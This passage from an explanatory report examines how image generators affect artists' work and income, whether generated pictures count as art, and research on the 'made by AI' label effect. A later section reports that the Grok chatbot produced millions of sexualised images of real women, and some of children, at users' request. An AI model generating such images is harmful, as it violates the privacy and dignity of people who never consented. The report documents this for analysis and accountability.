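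Only 0.49% of existing illustrators switched to mostly posting generated pictures. Newcomers posted about nine-tenths of the generated work, and illustrators who arrived with AI averaged 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for existing illustrators.

After the launch, the established illustrators posted 10.1% less relative to comic artists, or about two fewer pictures a year for the average illustrator. The busiest 1% posted about 15% less, while the least active half posted 7% more, perhaps because some used AI for sketches. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), an earlier study of Pixiv, had predicted that amateurs would suffer most, since middling generated pictures did better than middling human ones but could not compete with the best human ones. The two studies don't quite contradict each other, because an artist who posts only once a month may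 still be skilled.

Kim and colleagues also report a larger fall among commercial illustrators, whose posts usually link to a site where they sell something. These illustrators posted 14.3% less, compared with 9.4% less for the others. It sounds as if people who depended on their art for income were hit hardest. But each figure compares illustrators with comic artists of the same kind, and commercial comic artists posted about 12% more after the launch relative to other comic artists. Combining the estimates gives

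$$e^{\,0.114-0.055}-1\approx 0.06$$

Commercial illustrators' posting therefore rose by about 6% relative to that of other illustrators, perhaps because they needed to keep posting to earn a living. The larger fall depends on the assumption that, without NovelAI, commercial illustrators would have increased their output as much as commercial comic artists did.

The results for viewers are more worrying for artists. Each illustration made without AI received about 30% fewer new bookmarks a month, relative to comics. Artists on Pixiv earn money from viewers' attention by selling subscriptions, commissions and books, so losing bookmarks can reduce their income. Artists' distrust of AI cannot directly explain the fall, because viewers decide what to bookmark. The true loss may be smaller than 30%, because if some viewers moved from illustrations to comics, the comparison counts their bookmarks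 twice, as a loss for illustrations and a gain for comics.

Bookmarks also fell further for series that attracted more generated pictures. When a series received generated pictures equal to an extra 10% of its earlier monthly output, its bookmarks fell by about 11% more. Competition would produce this pattern, and a general decline in the popularity of illustrations would not easily explain it. Uploads showed a similar but much weaker pattern, which could be due to chance. The illustrators most exposed to AI began drawing a wider range of series and used fewer of the descriptive tags common on generated pictures.

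These effects cover only the first six months, with a generator that is now very old. Comics may also no longer be a safe comparison. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that British comic artists have lost work to AI and that clients have hired some of them to redraw or refine generated art.

### Sales, pay and employment

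Sales on the stock-image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied are a closer measure of income than posts and bookmarks, because contributors receive 33% of the net price each time someone licenses a picture. The number of new pictures made without AI that sold there fell by about a third, which is the clearest measured case of crowding out.

The damage varied by subject. In the smallest niches, production shifted almost entirely to AI. A photographer of rare orchids who had few competitors in 2022, for example, wouldn't have shared in the marketplace's growth unless she began using AI. Pictures of people were less affected than pictures of things, possibly because the site requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, which is hard to provide for an AI-generated person.

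Evidence from the commissions website Mihuashi is more hopeful, since total revenue from anime characters there appears to have risen after NovelAI's model leaked. But even if the total rose, artists who refused to use AI could have had large losses.

US pay data show no sudden collapse in artists' earnings after late 2022, and no sharp relative fall in the artistic occupations where large language models could do or help with more of the tasks. Some estimates show slower employment growth in these more exposed occupations, while others do not. Working hours changed more clearly than pay. Employers can stop hiring long before they change their pay scales, so early wage figures would not capture some of the harm. The comparison is also weak evidence about illustrators, because it ranks occupations by their exposure to language models, which may be high for a copywriter but minimal for an illustrator.

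### Asking artists

Artists can report lost work directly in surveys, but the results depend heavily on who conducts them. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) recruited most of their respondents through artists' social media and checked that they were professionals. Jiang is an illustrator as well as a researcher. Other surveys come from the UK's Association of Illustrators and Association of Photographers, which represent artists and campaign for tighter rules on AI training, and from Adobe, which sells design software and AI tools. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) describes a survey by Envato, which sells stock media and AI tools.

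| Respondents | Replies | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Professional visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe (Jiang and colleagues) | 378 | 61% reported disruption to their employment or business; 54% said AI had reduced their income; 85% never used generative AI at work |
| UK illustrators (their association) | 549 | 46% had lost work to AI; over half had earned less in the past year |
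| UK photographers (their association) | About 600 | 58% had lost commissioned work to AI |
| Creative professionals in the US and UK (Adobe) | 606 | 46.2% in the US and 51.2% in the UK saw AI as a threat to their profession; 84.8% in the US felt positive about its effect on brainstorming |
| Creative workers (Envato) | 1,033 | 58% used AI every day; one in four reported any financial gain |

These surveys probably describe different populations. In one, 85% never use generative AI at work, and in another, 58% use it every day. The second covers "creatives", a broader group than visual artists, and counts people as daily users even if they only use a chatbot for invoices. The organisers also reached different people. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a survey about AI's effects on the workplace may attract artists with strong negative views, and 99% of their respondents disliked generative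 AI. People who hear about a survey from a company that sells AI tools are likely to be more comfortable with those tools.

The Association of Illustrators said in *AI and the Future of Illustration*, its call for replies to the illustrators' survey, that the data would support campaigning and conversations with government. It asked illustrators to reply even if AI had not affected them, but those who had lost work had more reason to respond.

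新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed illustrators who had lost work to AI rose from 32% in 2025 to 46% a year later. In an earlier survey of writers, translators and illustrators, described in The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*, a quarter of the illustrators had lost work. The three samples differ, and the share who have ever lost work can rise even if losses come at a steady pace. Still, a rise from 32% to 46% would mean that about one in five illustrators who had not yet lost work did so within a year.

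Many illustrators also reported changes in the jobs they kept. Of the 549, 62% had received AI-generated pictures in a client's brief, 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one, and 31% had faced pressure to lower their fees. Among those who could put a figure on their losses, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in the past year, and nearly a quarter had lost £10,000 or more. The association warns against blaming AI for all of the profession's troubles, since a weak economy and years of cuts to creative budgets have also reduced work. This warning is more credible because the association campaigns against AI companies and had little to gain from making it.

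The photographers' survey has a particular problem with missing replies. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*, only about 20% of the association's 3,000 members responded. If a share $u$ of the other members had lost work, the share among all members is

$$0.2\times 0.58+0.8u$$

This could be anywhere from 12% (if none of them had) to 92% (if all of them had). Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

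The average loss of £34,900 per photographer is even less certain. PetaPixel gives the total as "£1,012 million", which must be a slip for £1.012 million, since PetaPixel converts it to $1.4 million. Dividing that total by the average gives 29, so the average seems to come from about 29 photographers, although nearly 350 said they had lost work. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) reports that the average was £14,400 in 2025, but with so few answers, a few large losses could account for much of the increase. The share of photographers who had lost work did not change.

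Respondents' incomes rose by 10% in the same year that so many reported losses. A photographer who loses product shoots to AI can make up the money by photographing weddings. The worst-affected photographers may also have already left the profession and the association.

The main evidence against displacement is Adobe's report that US job advertisements for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026. But the first count came from the websites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the second from the data company Revelio Labs, because Indeed had changed its policy. Adobe discloses the switch, but the change of source could easily produce an 8% difference by itself. Job advertisements also leave out most of the work at issue, since many illustrators are freelancers whose clients never advertise. Adobe's own interviews include reports of clients who now make their own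 social media pictures.

Together, the surveys show that many artists have lost some work to image generators, because hundreds of them report this about their own clients. The surveys can't show what share of all artists have lost work, or whether artists as a group earn less than they would have without AI. An artist may also wrongly blame AI when a client stops calling without giving a reason.

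### Licensing, opting out, payment and platform rules

Licensing would address the complaint about consent if artists knew what they were agreeing to and could afford to refuse, but a licensed generator could still take their customers. In a UK government consultation, 88% of respondents wanted to require licences for all training on copyrighted work, though people who respond to consultations are also self-selected.

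Five British creators' organisations, including the two behind the surveys of illustrators and photographers, launched a joint report in January 2026. Particle News' *UK creatives unveil AI report urging statutory licensing* lists consent first among the report's demands. But a statutory licence usually lets companies use work without permission if they pay a rate set by law, so artists get money in place of the right to refuse. Many artists would not accept that trade. In the photographers' survey, 89.9% had no interest in licensing their pictures for machine learning, though 98.4% wanted compensation for past use.

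Opt-out systems put the burden on artists. European Union law lets companies copy pictures for training unless the owner has reserved the rights to them. For pictures online, software must be able to read the reservation. Artists who have never heard of the rule haven't opted out, and a reservation may not carry over to copies that fans repost elsewhere. Opting out also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from an artist's work. In the photographers' survey, 85.3% wanted companies to have to wait until the owner opts in. Artists can also run their pictures through Glaze or Nightshade, programs that change pixels in ways people barely notice but that disrupt training. Artists can use these programs without anyone's cooperation, but developers may find ways around them.

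Payment for training data is unlikely to replace a lost income. Suppose a company divided $100 million a year equally among 160 million training pictures. Each would earn about 63 cents, and an illustrator with 500 pictures would receive about $313 a year, far less than many of the losses in the illustrators' survey. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* found in its mathematical model that payment could even make matters worse. For example, more artists might supply good pictures if they were paid, which would improve the generator that competes with them.

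A levy on generated pictures would address lost work more directly. People make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools, so a levy of a tenth of a cent on each would raise about $208 million a year. A government could spend the money on artists who have lost commissions, whether or not their pictures were in the training data. But the levy would not give artists control over their pictures, and someone would have to decide who had lost work because of AI.

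Websites can act faster than governments. Pixiv requires artists to label generated pictures, and in May 2023 it restricted bulk uploads and changed how viewers can filter out AI work. Kim and colleagues suggest separate pages for human-made and generated pictures, so that one doesn't distract viewers who want the other. In December 2022, ArtStation, a portfolio site popular with game and film artists, refused its members' demand for a ban on generated art. Many of the conventions where Jiang and colleagues' respondents sell their work forbid it.

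Such rules can protect artists' audiences wherever people go specifically to find human-made work. Some customers do care whether a person made the work, and one illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of generated art had brought in more customers. But a website can only govern what people post there, so its rules don't apply if Amir makes his menu picture in ChatGPT and sends it straight to the printer.

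## Whether generated pictures count as art

People arguing about "AI art" often confuse three questions, which can have different answers: whether a picture is attractive, whether it is art, and whether the person behind it deserves credit. A customer can buy a generated picture because it suits her website and have no view on whether it is art. A sunset is attractive but isn't art. *Fountain*, the urinal that Marcel Duchamp submitted to an exhibition in 1917, appears in most histories of modern art, though few people find it beautiful and Duchamp deserves no credit for making the urinal itself. A forger may deserve credit for his brushwork but not for the composition he copied.

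An illustrator angry about Allen's prize in Colorado could have agreed with the judges that the picture looked good and still thought that Allen hadn't earned the prize.

### The argument that art needs intention and experience

The usual argument against generated art has three premises:

1. A picture is art only if its maker meant something by it and drew on experience to make it.
2. An image generator means nothing by its pictures and has experienced nothing.
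3. The generator is the maker of the pictures it produces.

If all three are true, generated pictures aren't art, however good they look.

Loakman and Lin's respondents mostly denied that AI can make art. The paper notes that people often connect art with intention and with the experience of living in a body. This connection helps explain how a painting of a grieving face differs from a damp stain that happens to look like one. The painter may have had a reason for making the eyes so small, whereas no one intended the stain to look as it does.

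Some philosophers instead define art as whatever galleries, critics and museums treat as art. On that view, some generated pictures already qualify. May's *The National Portrait Gallery is hosting AI portraits* (2026) reports that the gallery displayed AI-generated images in a commission by the artist Es Devlin. But people still disagree about whether such pictures deserve a place in galleries. May's *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* (2026) reports that an exhibition of AI-generated art at a Belfast gallery split creative professionals evenly.

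Few people would say that an image generator has experiences of its own. A defender could correctly point out that it learned what grief looks like from artists who had felt it. Those artists may deserve some of the credit for what it produces, but none of them meant anything by the particular picture it generates.

### The reply that the user supplies the intention

Defenders of generated art mostly argue that the maker is the person who has the idea, asks for the picture, rejects the bad versions and edits the good one. They regard the generator as her tool, and the intention and experience as hers.

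Critics compare the user of an image generator to a patron who commissions a portrait. Like the user, the patron asks for a picture, rejects sketches and demands changes, yet nobody calls him the artist. But a painter makes all the decisions the patron leaves open, while nobody makes those decisions when someone uses a generator. The comparison shows that asking for a picture isn't enough to make someone an artist, but it doesn't rule out calling a user an artist if he does much more than ask.

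An artist also doesn't have to intend every detail. Jackson Pollock couldn't plan where each drop of paint would land. It seems enough that someone chose the features that matter most, or noticed them and kept them for a reason. By this standard, some generated pictures would count as art and others wouldn't.

Suppose Beth types "my daughter riding a dragon" and keeps the first result. She chose the subject, but the generator determined the dragon's pose, the light and the girl's expression, and different starting noise would have changed them all. She can't explain why the dragon looks sad. By this standard, her picture is barely art and she deserves credit only for a nice idea, though the picture may still be lovely and her daughter may treasure it.

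Allen used at least 624 prompts and revisions, and he could presumably explain why he rejected hundreds of versions. The number alone is weak evidence, because someone could make that many attempts at random. He meets the standard if each revision responded to something wrong with the one before, and he then deserves credit for his judgement and persistence, though not for skill at painting.

The US Copyright Office was willing to register Allen's Photoshop edits, but not the parts that Midjourney and the enlarging program had generated. Allen refused to leave those parts out of his claim, so the office refused to register the picture. That decision concerns who counts as an author in law. It doesn't settle whether the picture is art, since works such as the *Mona Lisa* are art without being under copyright.

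Photography is the hardest case for the critics. Like an image generator, a camera fills in thousands of details that nobody chose, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. If the machine that fills in the details is the maker, photographs aren't art, a conclusion few people would accept today. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, partly because the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had posed him and arranged the costume and light.

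Critics can answer that a photographer sees the scene before she takes the picture, and that the picture records something she encountered, whereas a generator's user sees what she has made only afterwards. This difference in control and experience is real but not sharp. A wildlife photographer who leaves a motion-triggered camera in a forest isn't there when it takes a picture, and she also sees the result only afterwards. Most photographs are ordinary snapshots and a few are art because of the choices behind them, and the same is probably true of generated pictures.

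### How much human involvement people want

Many people seem to apply a similar standard. Béchard and Kreiman, in *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, asked 150 US volunteers on Prolific whether people who use AI to make art should count as artists. Only 13% said yes without conditions, and 31% said no. The largest group, 42%, said they should count only if they give the AI significant guidance. So 55% would accept some users as artists, but few would accept Beth. The question didn't define "significant", so respondents could have had in mind anything from three revisions to Allen's 624.

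Béchard and Kreiman also asked people to name their favourite work of art and imagine learning that AI had made it with no human involvement. About 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings wouldn't change, and nearly 5% said they would like it more. Respondents may have overestimated how much their feelings would change, or answered out of loyalty to the artist. The sample was also small, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

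Human involvement may not entirely remove people's dislike of AI-generated work. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments in which readers thought less of creative writing when they learned that AI had generated all or part of it. The researchers found this reaction difficult to reduce.

### Whether people can tell

People are only slightly better than chance at telling good AI-generated pictures from human-made ones. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people correctly identified AI-generated pictures 56% and 62% of the time. In the largest test, in late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten showed readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The blog's author had left out generated pictures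 with obvious faults such as mangled hands, so the test measures how well people judge carefully chosen pictures rather than all the pictures they see online.

Newer generators make it harder to tell generated pictures from human ones. *Where does the bias begin?* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 paintings made with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, each shown beside a human painting. More than 240 people, whose pay depended on their accuracy, tried to pick out the generated ones. For most of the paintings, a statistical test could not distinguish their accuracy from chance. But each painting had only about 60 judges, so this group could include a painting that 62% of them correctly identified.

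Chen and colleagues also found that people tend to believe a person made the picture they like best. Readers of the blog had named a favourite picture, and 9,152 of them had also judged whether a person made it. The table compares their judgements with those of people who chose a different favourite.

| | Judged human-made by those who chose it | Judged human-made by everyone else |
|---|---|---|
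| Human-made favourites | 87% | 65% |
| AI-generated favourites | 68% | 46% |

People were 22 percentage points more likely to believe a human had made a picture if they liked it, whether it was human-made or generated. The gap in this belief between human-made and generated pictures was 19 points whether or not people liked them, so people were no better at telling the two apart when they liked the pictures. AI made six of the ten most popular pictures, including the top one.

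Of the respondents who gave AI art the lowest rating, 47% chose a generated picture as their favourite, and 80% of that group believed that a person had made it. This is strong evidence that generated pictures can be attractive, at least to readers of one blog. It isn't evidence that these respondents were wrong to dislike AI art, because they may have objected to how it is made.

Respondents named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so they may have liked a picture because they believed a human made it, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues therefore re-analysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote each one. A guess of "human" was 11.5 percentage points more likely for each extra point on a seven-point quality scale. This fits the idea that people take their enjoyment of a poem as a sign that a human wrote it, though some may have guessed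 the author while still reading, before they rated the poem.

### The label effect

To measure how the label "made by AI" affects ratings, researchers show all participants the same picture. A randomly chosen half see it labeled as made by a human, and the other half see it labeled as made by AI. Any difference in average rating beyond chance is the label effect, since only the label varied. Comparing ratings of human pictures with ratings of generated ones can't isolate this effect, because the pictures themselves differ.

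Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, ran an early experiment with 149 people and 30 paintings, all generated with the website Artbreeder. Each person saw about half of the paintings labelled as human-made and the rest labelled as AI-made, assigned at random, and rated them from 1 to 5. Paintings labelled as human-made scored higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. A second study with 148 people reproduced the main results.

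Among the newest replications is *Will people embrace AI art?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which 60 Chinese students rated 80 generated paintings. The reported effects look several times larger than those of Bellaiche and colleagues. Both papers use Cohen's $d$, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, but they calculated it differently. The figures in the newer paper match a formula for two separate groups, although the same students rated paintings with both labels. A fairer comparison divides the average difference by how much that difference varies from person to person. With the test statistic $t$ and $n$ participants, this is

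$$d_z=\frac{t}{\sqrt n}$$

The last column of the table estimates how many people rated the human-labelled paintings higher on average, assuming the differences follow a bell curve.

| Study | Measure | Reported $d$ | $d_z$ | Favoured the human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellaiche and colleagues | Liking | 0.17 | 0.22 | 59% |
| | Beauty | 0.22 | 0.29 | 61% |
| | Profundity | 0.47 | 0.63 | 74% |
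| | Worth | 0.61 | 0.82 | 79% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Liking | 0.73 | 0.51 | 70% |
| | Creativity | 0.63 | 0.44 | 67% |
| | Aesthetic value | 0.92 | 0.65 | 74% |
| | Delicacy | 0.81 | 0.58 | 72% |

On this measure, the newer study's effect on liking is a little over twice the older study's, although the reported figures suggest it is four times as large. The newer study's design is also weaker, because each painting had the same label for every participant. But other students had rated the two sets about equally without labels, so it is unlikely that the human-labelled paintings were simply better.

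Wang and colleagues found the effect again with their Gemini paintings, swapping the labels between two groups, so better pictures have not made it disappear. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) also found it among 470 Americans.

The best summary of the field is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) found a small negative effect on feelings and liking (94 results from 27 studies) and a moderate one on judgements of meaning, such as profundity and creativity (49 results from 26 studies). By convention, a small effect is a $d$ of about 0.2 and a moderate one is about 0.5. The meta-analysis also found a small effect on how people perceived features such as colour, but this came from only six studies.

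The results varied a good deal. Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that the effect was weaker among younger people and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. Many experiments described AI as an artist working alone, which de Rooij thinks provokes people and misrepresents how artists use AI. The studies predate October 2024, so they can't show whether people have since become used to generated pictures.

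Evidence from writing is mixed. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), 556 readers showed a bias of 13.7 percentage points toward literary passages labeled as human-written. But in *Know Your Author* (2026), labels made no reliable difference to how 254 people rated very short stories. With about 85 people per label, that experiment could easily have missed an effect size below about 0.4, and most of the effects found for liking pictures are that small. Each reader also saw only one story, and so only one label, while people who see both labels side by side may guess what the researchers are looking for.

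### Why the label lowers ratings

One explanation is that people value effort and assume that AI makes none. Zhang and colleagues tested this by inventing a generator called SuperPainter, which had supposedly cost 500 million yuan and took 30 to 40 minutes to make each picture. Sixty students rated its paintings above those of "ordinary AI" for creativity, aesthetic value and delicacy, but still below those of human artists. The students didn't like SuperPainter's paintings significantly more than the ordinary AI's. The description of SuperPainter is also a poor test of effort, because being expensive and slow makes a program sound better.

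In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that signs of effort, especially videos of the process and the time spent, made people think better of both human and AI work. But *Know Your Author* gives a reason to doubt that effort explains much. Readers in that study thought the human-labelled stories had taken far longer to write (about 148 minutes on average), yet enjoyed them barely more than the AI-labelled ones. If enjoyment depended heavily on effort, such a large difference in perceived writing time should have shown up in the ratings.

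Another possibility is that an AI label leaves viewers without a person to connect with through the picture. This would explain why the label lowers ratings of profundity more than ratings of beauty, since colours can be pretty even if nobody meant anything by them. It would also fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the gap in liking shrank when the paintings came with curatorial descriptions of about 30 words. The descriptions gave viewers a meaning to find even when they believed nobody had intended one. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, students said they paid more attention to a painting's emotions when it had a human label. The researchers found this only after their planned comparison had failed, so it needs repeating.

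Moral disapproval probably matters too, although few experiments address it directly. Zhang and colleagues told 120 students about a company that was testing an AI model. Half heard that the model would help the company's artists, and half heard that it would replace some of them if it performed well. The students then chose between paintings labelled as the AI's and paintings labelled as the employees'. Those who had heard about replacement chose the AI's paintings much less often ($d=1.26$ for preference). Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a reaction to threat, but the students may have chosen the employees' paintings to protect the artists' jobs. A better test of moral disapproval would tell a random half of viewers that every artist in the training data had agreed and been paid. If the label effect shrank among those viewers, some of it must come from objections to how companies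 train generators.

People may also rate AI art lower to defend the belief that creativity is uniquely human. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who found AI-labelled works less creative and felt less awe. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) reports that the bias was stronger in people who believed that only humans can be creative. But that belief could lower ratings without any feeling of threat, because someone who thinks machines can't be creative will naturally call a machine's picture uncreative. Malecki and colleagues found that seeing supposedly AI-made art did not significantly change how threatening people thought AI was.

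The label also made no significant difference when Zhang and colleagues asked students to rate new uses for materials, such as making belts from resin. If people were defending human creativity in general, they should have rated AI's ideas lower too. The result fits better with the idea that people value art as contact with its maker, since people don't usually read a list of uses for resin to get to know its author. But only about half of the 102 students saw labels, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

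No single explanation covers all of this. The lack of a human maker best explains the larger effect on meaning. Moral disapproval could be just as important, but no one has properly tested it.

### Bias or reasonable use of information

The case for calling the label effect a bias is that the picture hasn't changed. Someone who finds a painting less beautiful after reading a label seems to be rating the label. The effect on perceived colour is particularly hard to defend, because a picture's origin has no bearing on how bright it is. Haverals also tested 13 AI models and found a pro-human bias of 34.3 percentage points, much larger than people's. The models presumably learned it from human writing and feedback, which suggests that a rater can show the effect out of habit, without any personal experience of art.

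However, people routinely use facts about origin to judge human art. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* describes studies in which information about an artist's intentions, thinking or skill changed how people rated the work. Bellaiche and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred paintings labelled as originals to identical ones labelled as forgeries. Few would call that irrational. A viewer judging how profound a picture is may want to know whether anyone was trying to tell her something, and a buyer judging its value should care that a generator could quickly make a thousand more like it.

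Both sides are partly right, because the ratings measure different things. In Bellaiche and colleagues' experiment, the label affected ratings of worth and profundity most and ratings of liking and beauty least. A picture's origin is more relevant to the first two, so most of the effect looks like a reasonable use of that information, while a smaller part looks like bias in judging the picture's appearance.

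Wang and colleagues found that the effect was much smaller when viewers had to keep a four-digit number in mind while looking at each painting. An automatic reaction against AI should have persisted despite the distraction, so the result suggests that viewers were thinking about what the label meant. They may also have paid less attention to the label itself.

A crude label can mislead even a reasonable viewer. "Made by AI" describes Beth's picture and Allen's equally well, but many of Béchard and Kreiman's respondents cared about the person's contribution. A label describing what the person did would be more useful to them, but someone would have to check its accuracy.

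## Harm to people who did not ask for the pictures

The sum for Amir, Beth and Carl put the public $58.42 ahead, but it left out external costs, the harms to people who neither made nor chose the pictures. A woman whose colleague generates a fake nude photograph of her is harmed in this way. She isn't a customer of the image generator, so figures for usage, sales and consumer surplus don't include her. When an illustrator loses a commission, her customer saves the fee, but nobody saves anything when this woman loses her privacy.

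### How every user can gain while the public loses

Suppose people make a million pictures with a free generator, and each is worth 5 cents to its user on average. The users gain $50,000. One picture in 10,000 is a fake sexual photograph of a real person, and each one harms its victim as much as losing $1,000 would. The total harm to the 100 victims is equivalent to losing $100,000. Although every user got what they wanted, the public is $50,000 worse off.

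Let $b$ be the average benefit of a picture to its user, $s$ the share of pictures that harm someone else, and $h$ the average harm each of those does. The net benefit per picture is

$$b - sh$$

This is negative whenever $s$ is greater than $b/h$. In the example, the public is worse off once more than one picture in 20,000 is harmful.

Humiliation has no exact price, and these amounts are invented. But a rare harm can outweigh a small benefit to millions of people, so having many satisfied users doesn't prove that the public gains. The example also doesn't show that the world would be better without the generator, because if the company refused those 100 requests, the users would keep nearly all of their $50,000.

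### Sexual images made without consent

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. Users of the social network X can write to Grok's public account under anyone's post, and its answer appears in the same thread. In December 2025 the company let all users generate and edit pictures this way. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many were responses to requests to undress women in real photographs or put them in sexual poses. Some of the photographs were of children.

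Several groups measured how much of the output was sexual. Conger and colleagues, in The New York Times, used AI models to examine 525,000 images and checked some by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used a random sample of 20,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a similar number. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) covers a later period, after X had restricted the feature.

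| Source | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% (1.8 million) |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% (3 million) |
| AI Forensics | Up to early January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok made it | 3% |

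The January figures from AI Forensics and the newspaper are closer than they look. AI Forensics found that 81% of the lightly dressed people in its images appeared to be women. That works out to about 43% of all its images, close to the newspaper's 41%.

None of these three shares measures how many pictures were made without consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear and didn't look at what users had asked for. CCDH's total therefore includes pictures of invented people and of users who wanted such a picture of themselves.

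CCDH's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Because of sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls them "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That is too definite, since some may fall outside the legal definition. Even if only a tenth fell within it, there would be more than 2,000 illegal images in 11 days.

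X limited Grok's picture-making to paying users on 8 January. The following week, it said nobody could use the public account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok's separate app and website kept making sexual pictures in private. The abuse on X also continued, and Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases among 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made a picture. In 57 of these cases, the user claimed to be the person shown. The drop from 65% to 3% exaggerates the effect of the new limits, because the January count included pictures of invented women in swimsuits and this study did not.

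About 81% of the people in the confirmed cases appeared to be women. Fontana and colleagues' software classed 23% as private individuals, but it matched the human reviewers on people's public roles only 52% of the time, so the 23% figure is very rough. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that most targets on one board of the anonymous forum 4chan were not celebrities.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. This is the best figure for how many people are affected, but it leaves out victims who never found out.

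Women in public life are probably at greater risk. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 46 women, one in six of the female members, are "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That figure needs care, because only eight members, all of them women, had manipulated sexual pictures online at the time. For 22 members, the researchers found pages that showed the person's biography or portrait beside a link to an undressing tool, which is a threat but not yet a manipulated picture.

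A fake nude can harm the person it depicts even if it reveals nothing about them. Viewers may not know it is fake, and the victim still has to face colleagues who have seen it. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 victims of sexual image abuse, including abuse with real photographs, who described isolation and broken relationships as well as distress.

### What governments have done

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Larger investigations have been slow. The British regulator Ofcom opened one into X on 12 January and can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, with no findings against X, and that Ofcom had by then narrowed it to illegal content. The European Commission's investigation was also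 undecided in early December. Vergnolle points out that X had filed three yearly reports on the risks of its service without assessing Grok in any of them.

In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and accuses X of misleading the public about its new limits.

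The United States and the United Kingdom now also legally require websites to remove such pictures within 48 hours, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had weeks left to put protections in place. Other people may see a picture before a website removes it, and removal usually depends on the victim finding and reporting it. Fontana and colleagues describe a test in which researchers reported sexual pictures on X. Reports that the pictures were non-consensual led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints got pictures removed quickly. Another study they cite found no drop in activity on three forums after a new US law.

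The European Union's ban, in force since 2 December 2026, applies earlier, when someone sells or uses the system. Companies may not offer a system in the EU unless it has adequate safeguards against making these pictures (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers realistic pictures of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of the person in "sexually explicit activities" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, so they may not break this rule.

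On the afternoon the ban began, nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received over 38 million visits in October. The prospect of a ban had not driven most of them offline, though a check on the first day can't show whether enforcement will work.

### False pictures and doubt about true ones

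A photograph used to be fairly good evidence that something had happened, because faking one convincingly took skill. In May 2023 a generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and US share prices dipped for a few minutes before officials said there had been no explosion. People who had never seen the picture could have lost money by selling during the dip.

It is hard to measure how much false news depends on generated pictures. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024. Meta has an interest in a low number, fact-checkers see only part of what people post, and generators have improved a lot since then. Still, the figure supports the usual reply that liars don't need AI, since an old photograph of a flood with a false caption can mislead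 people just as well.

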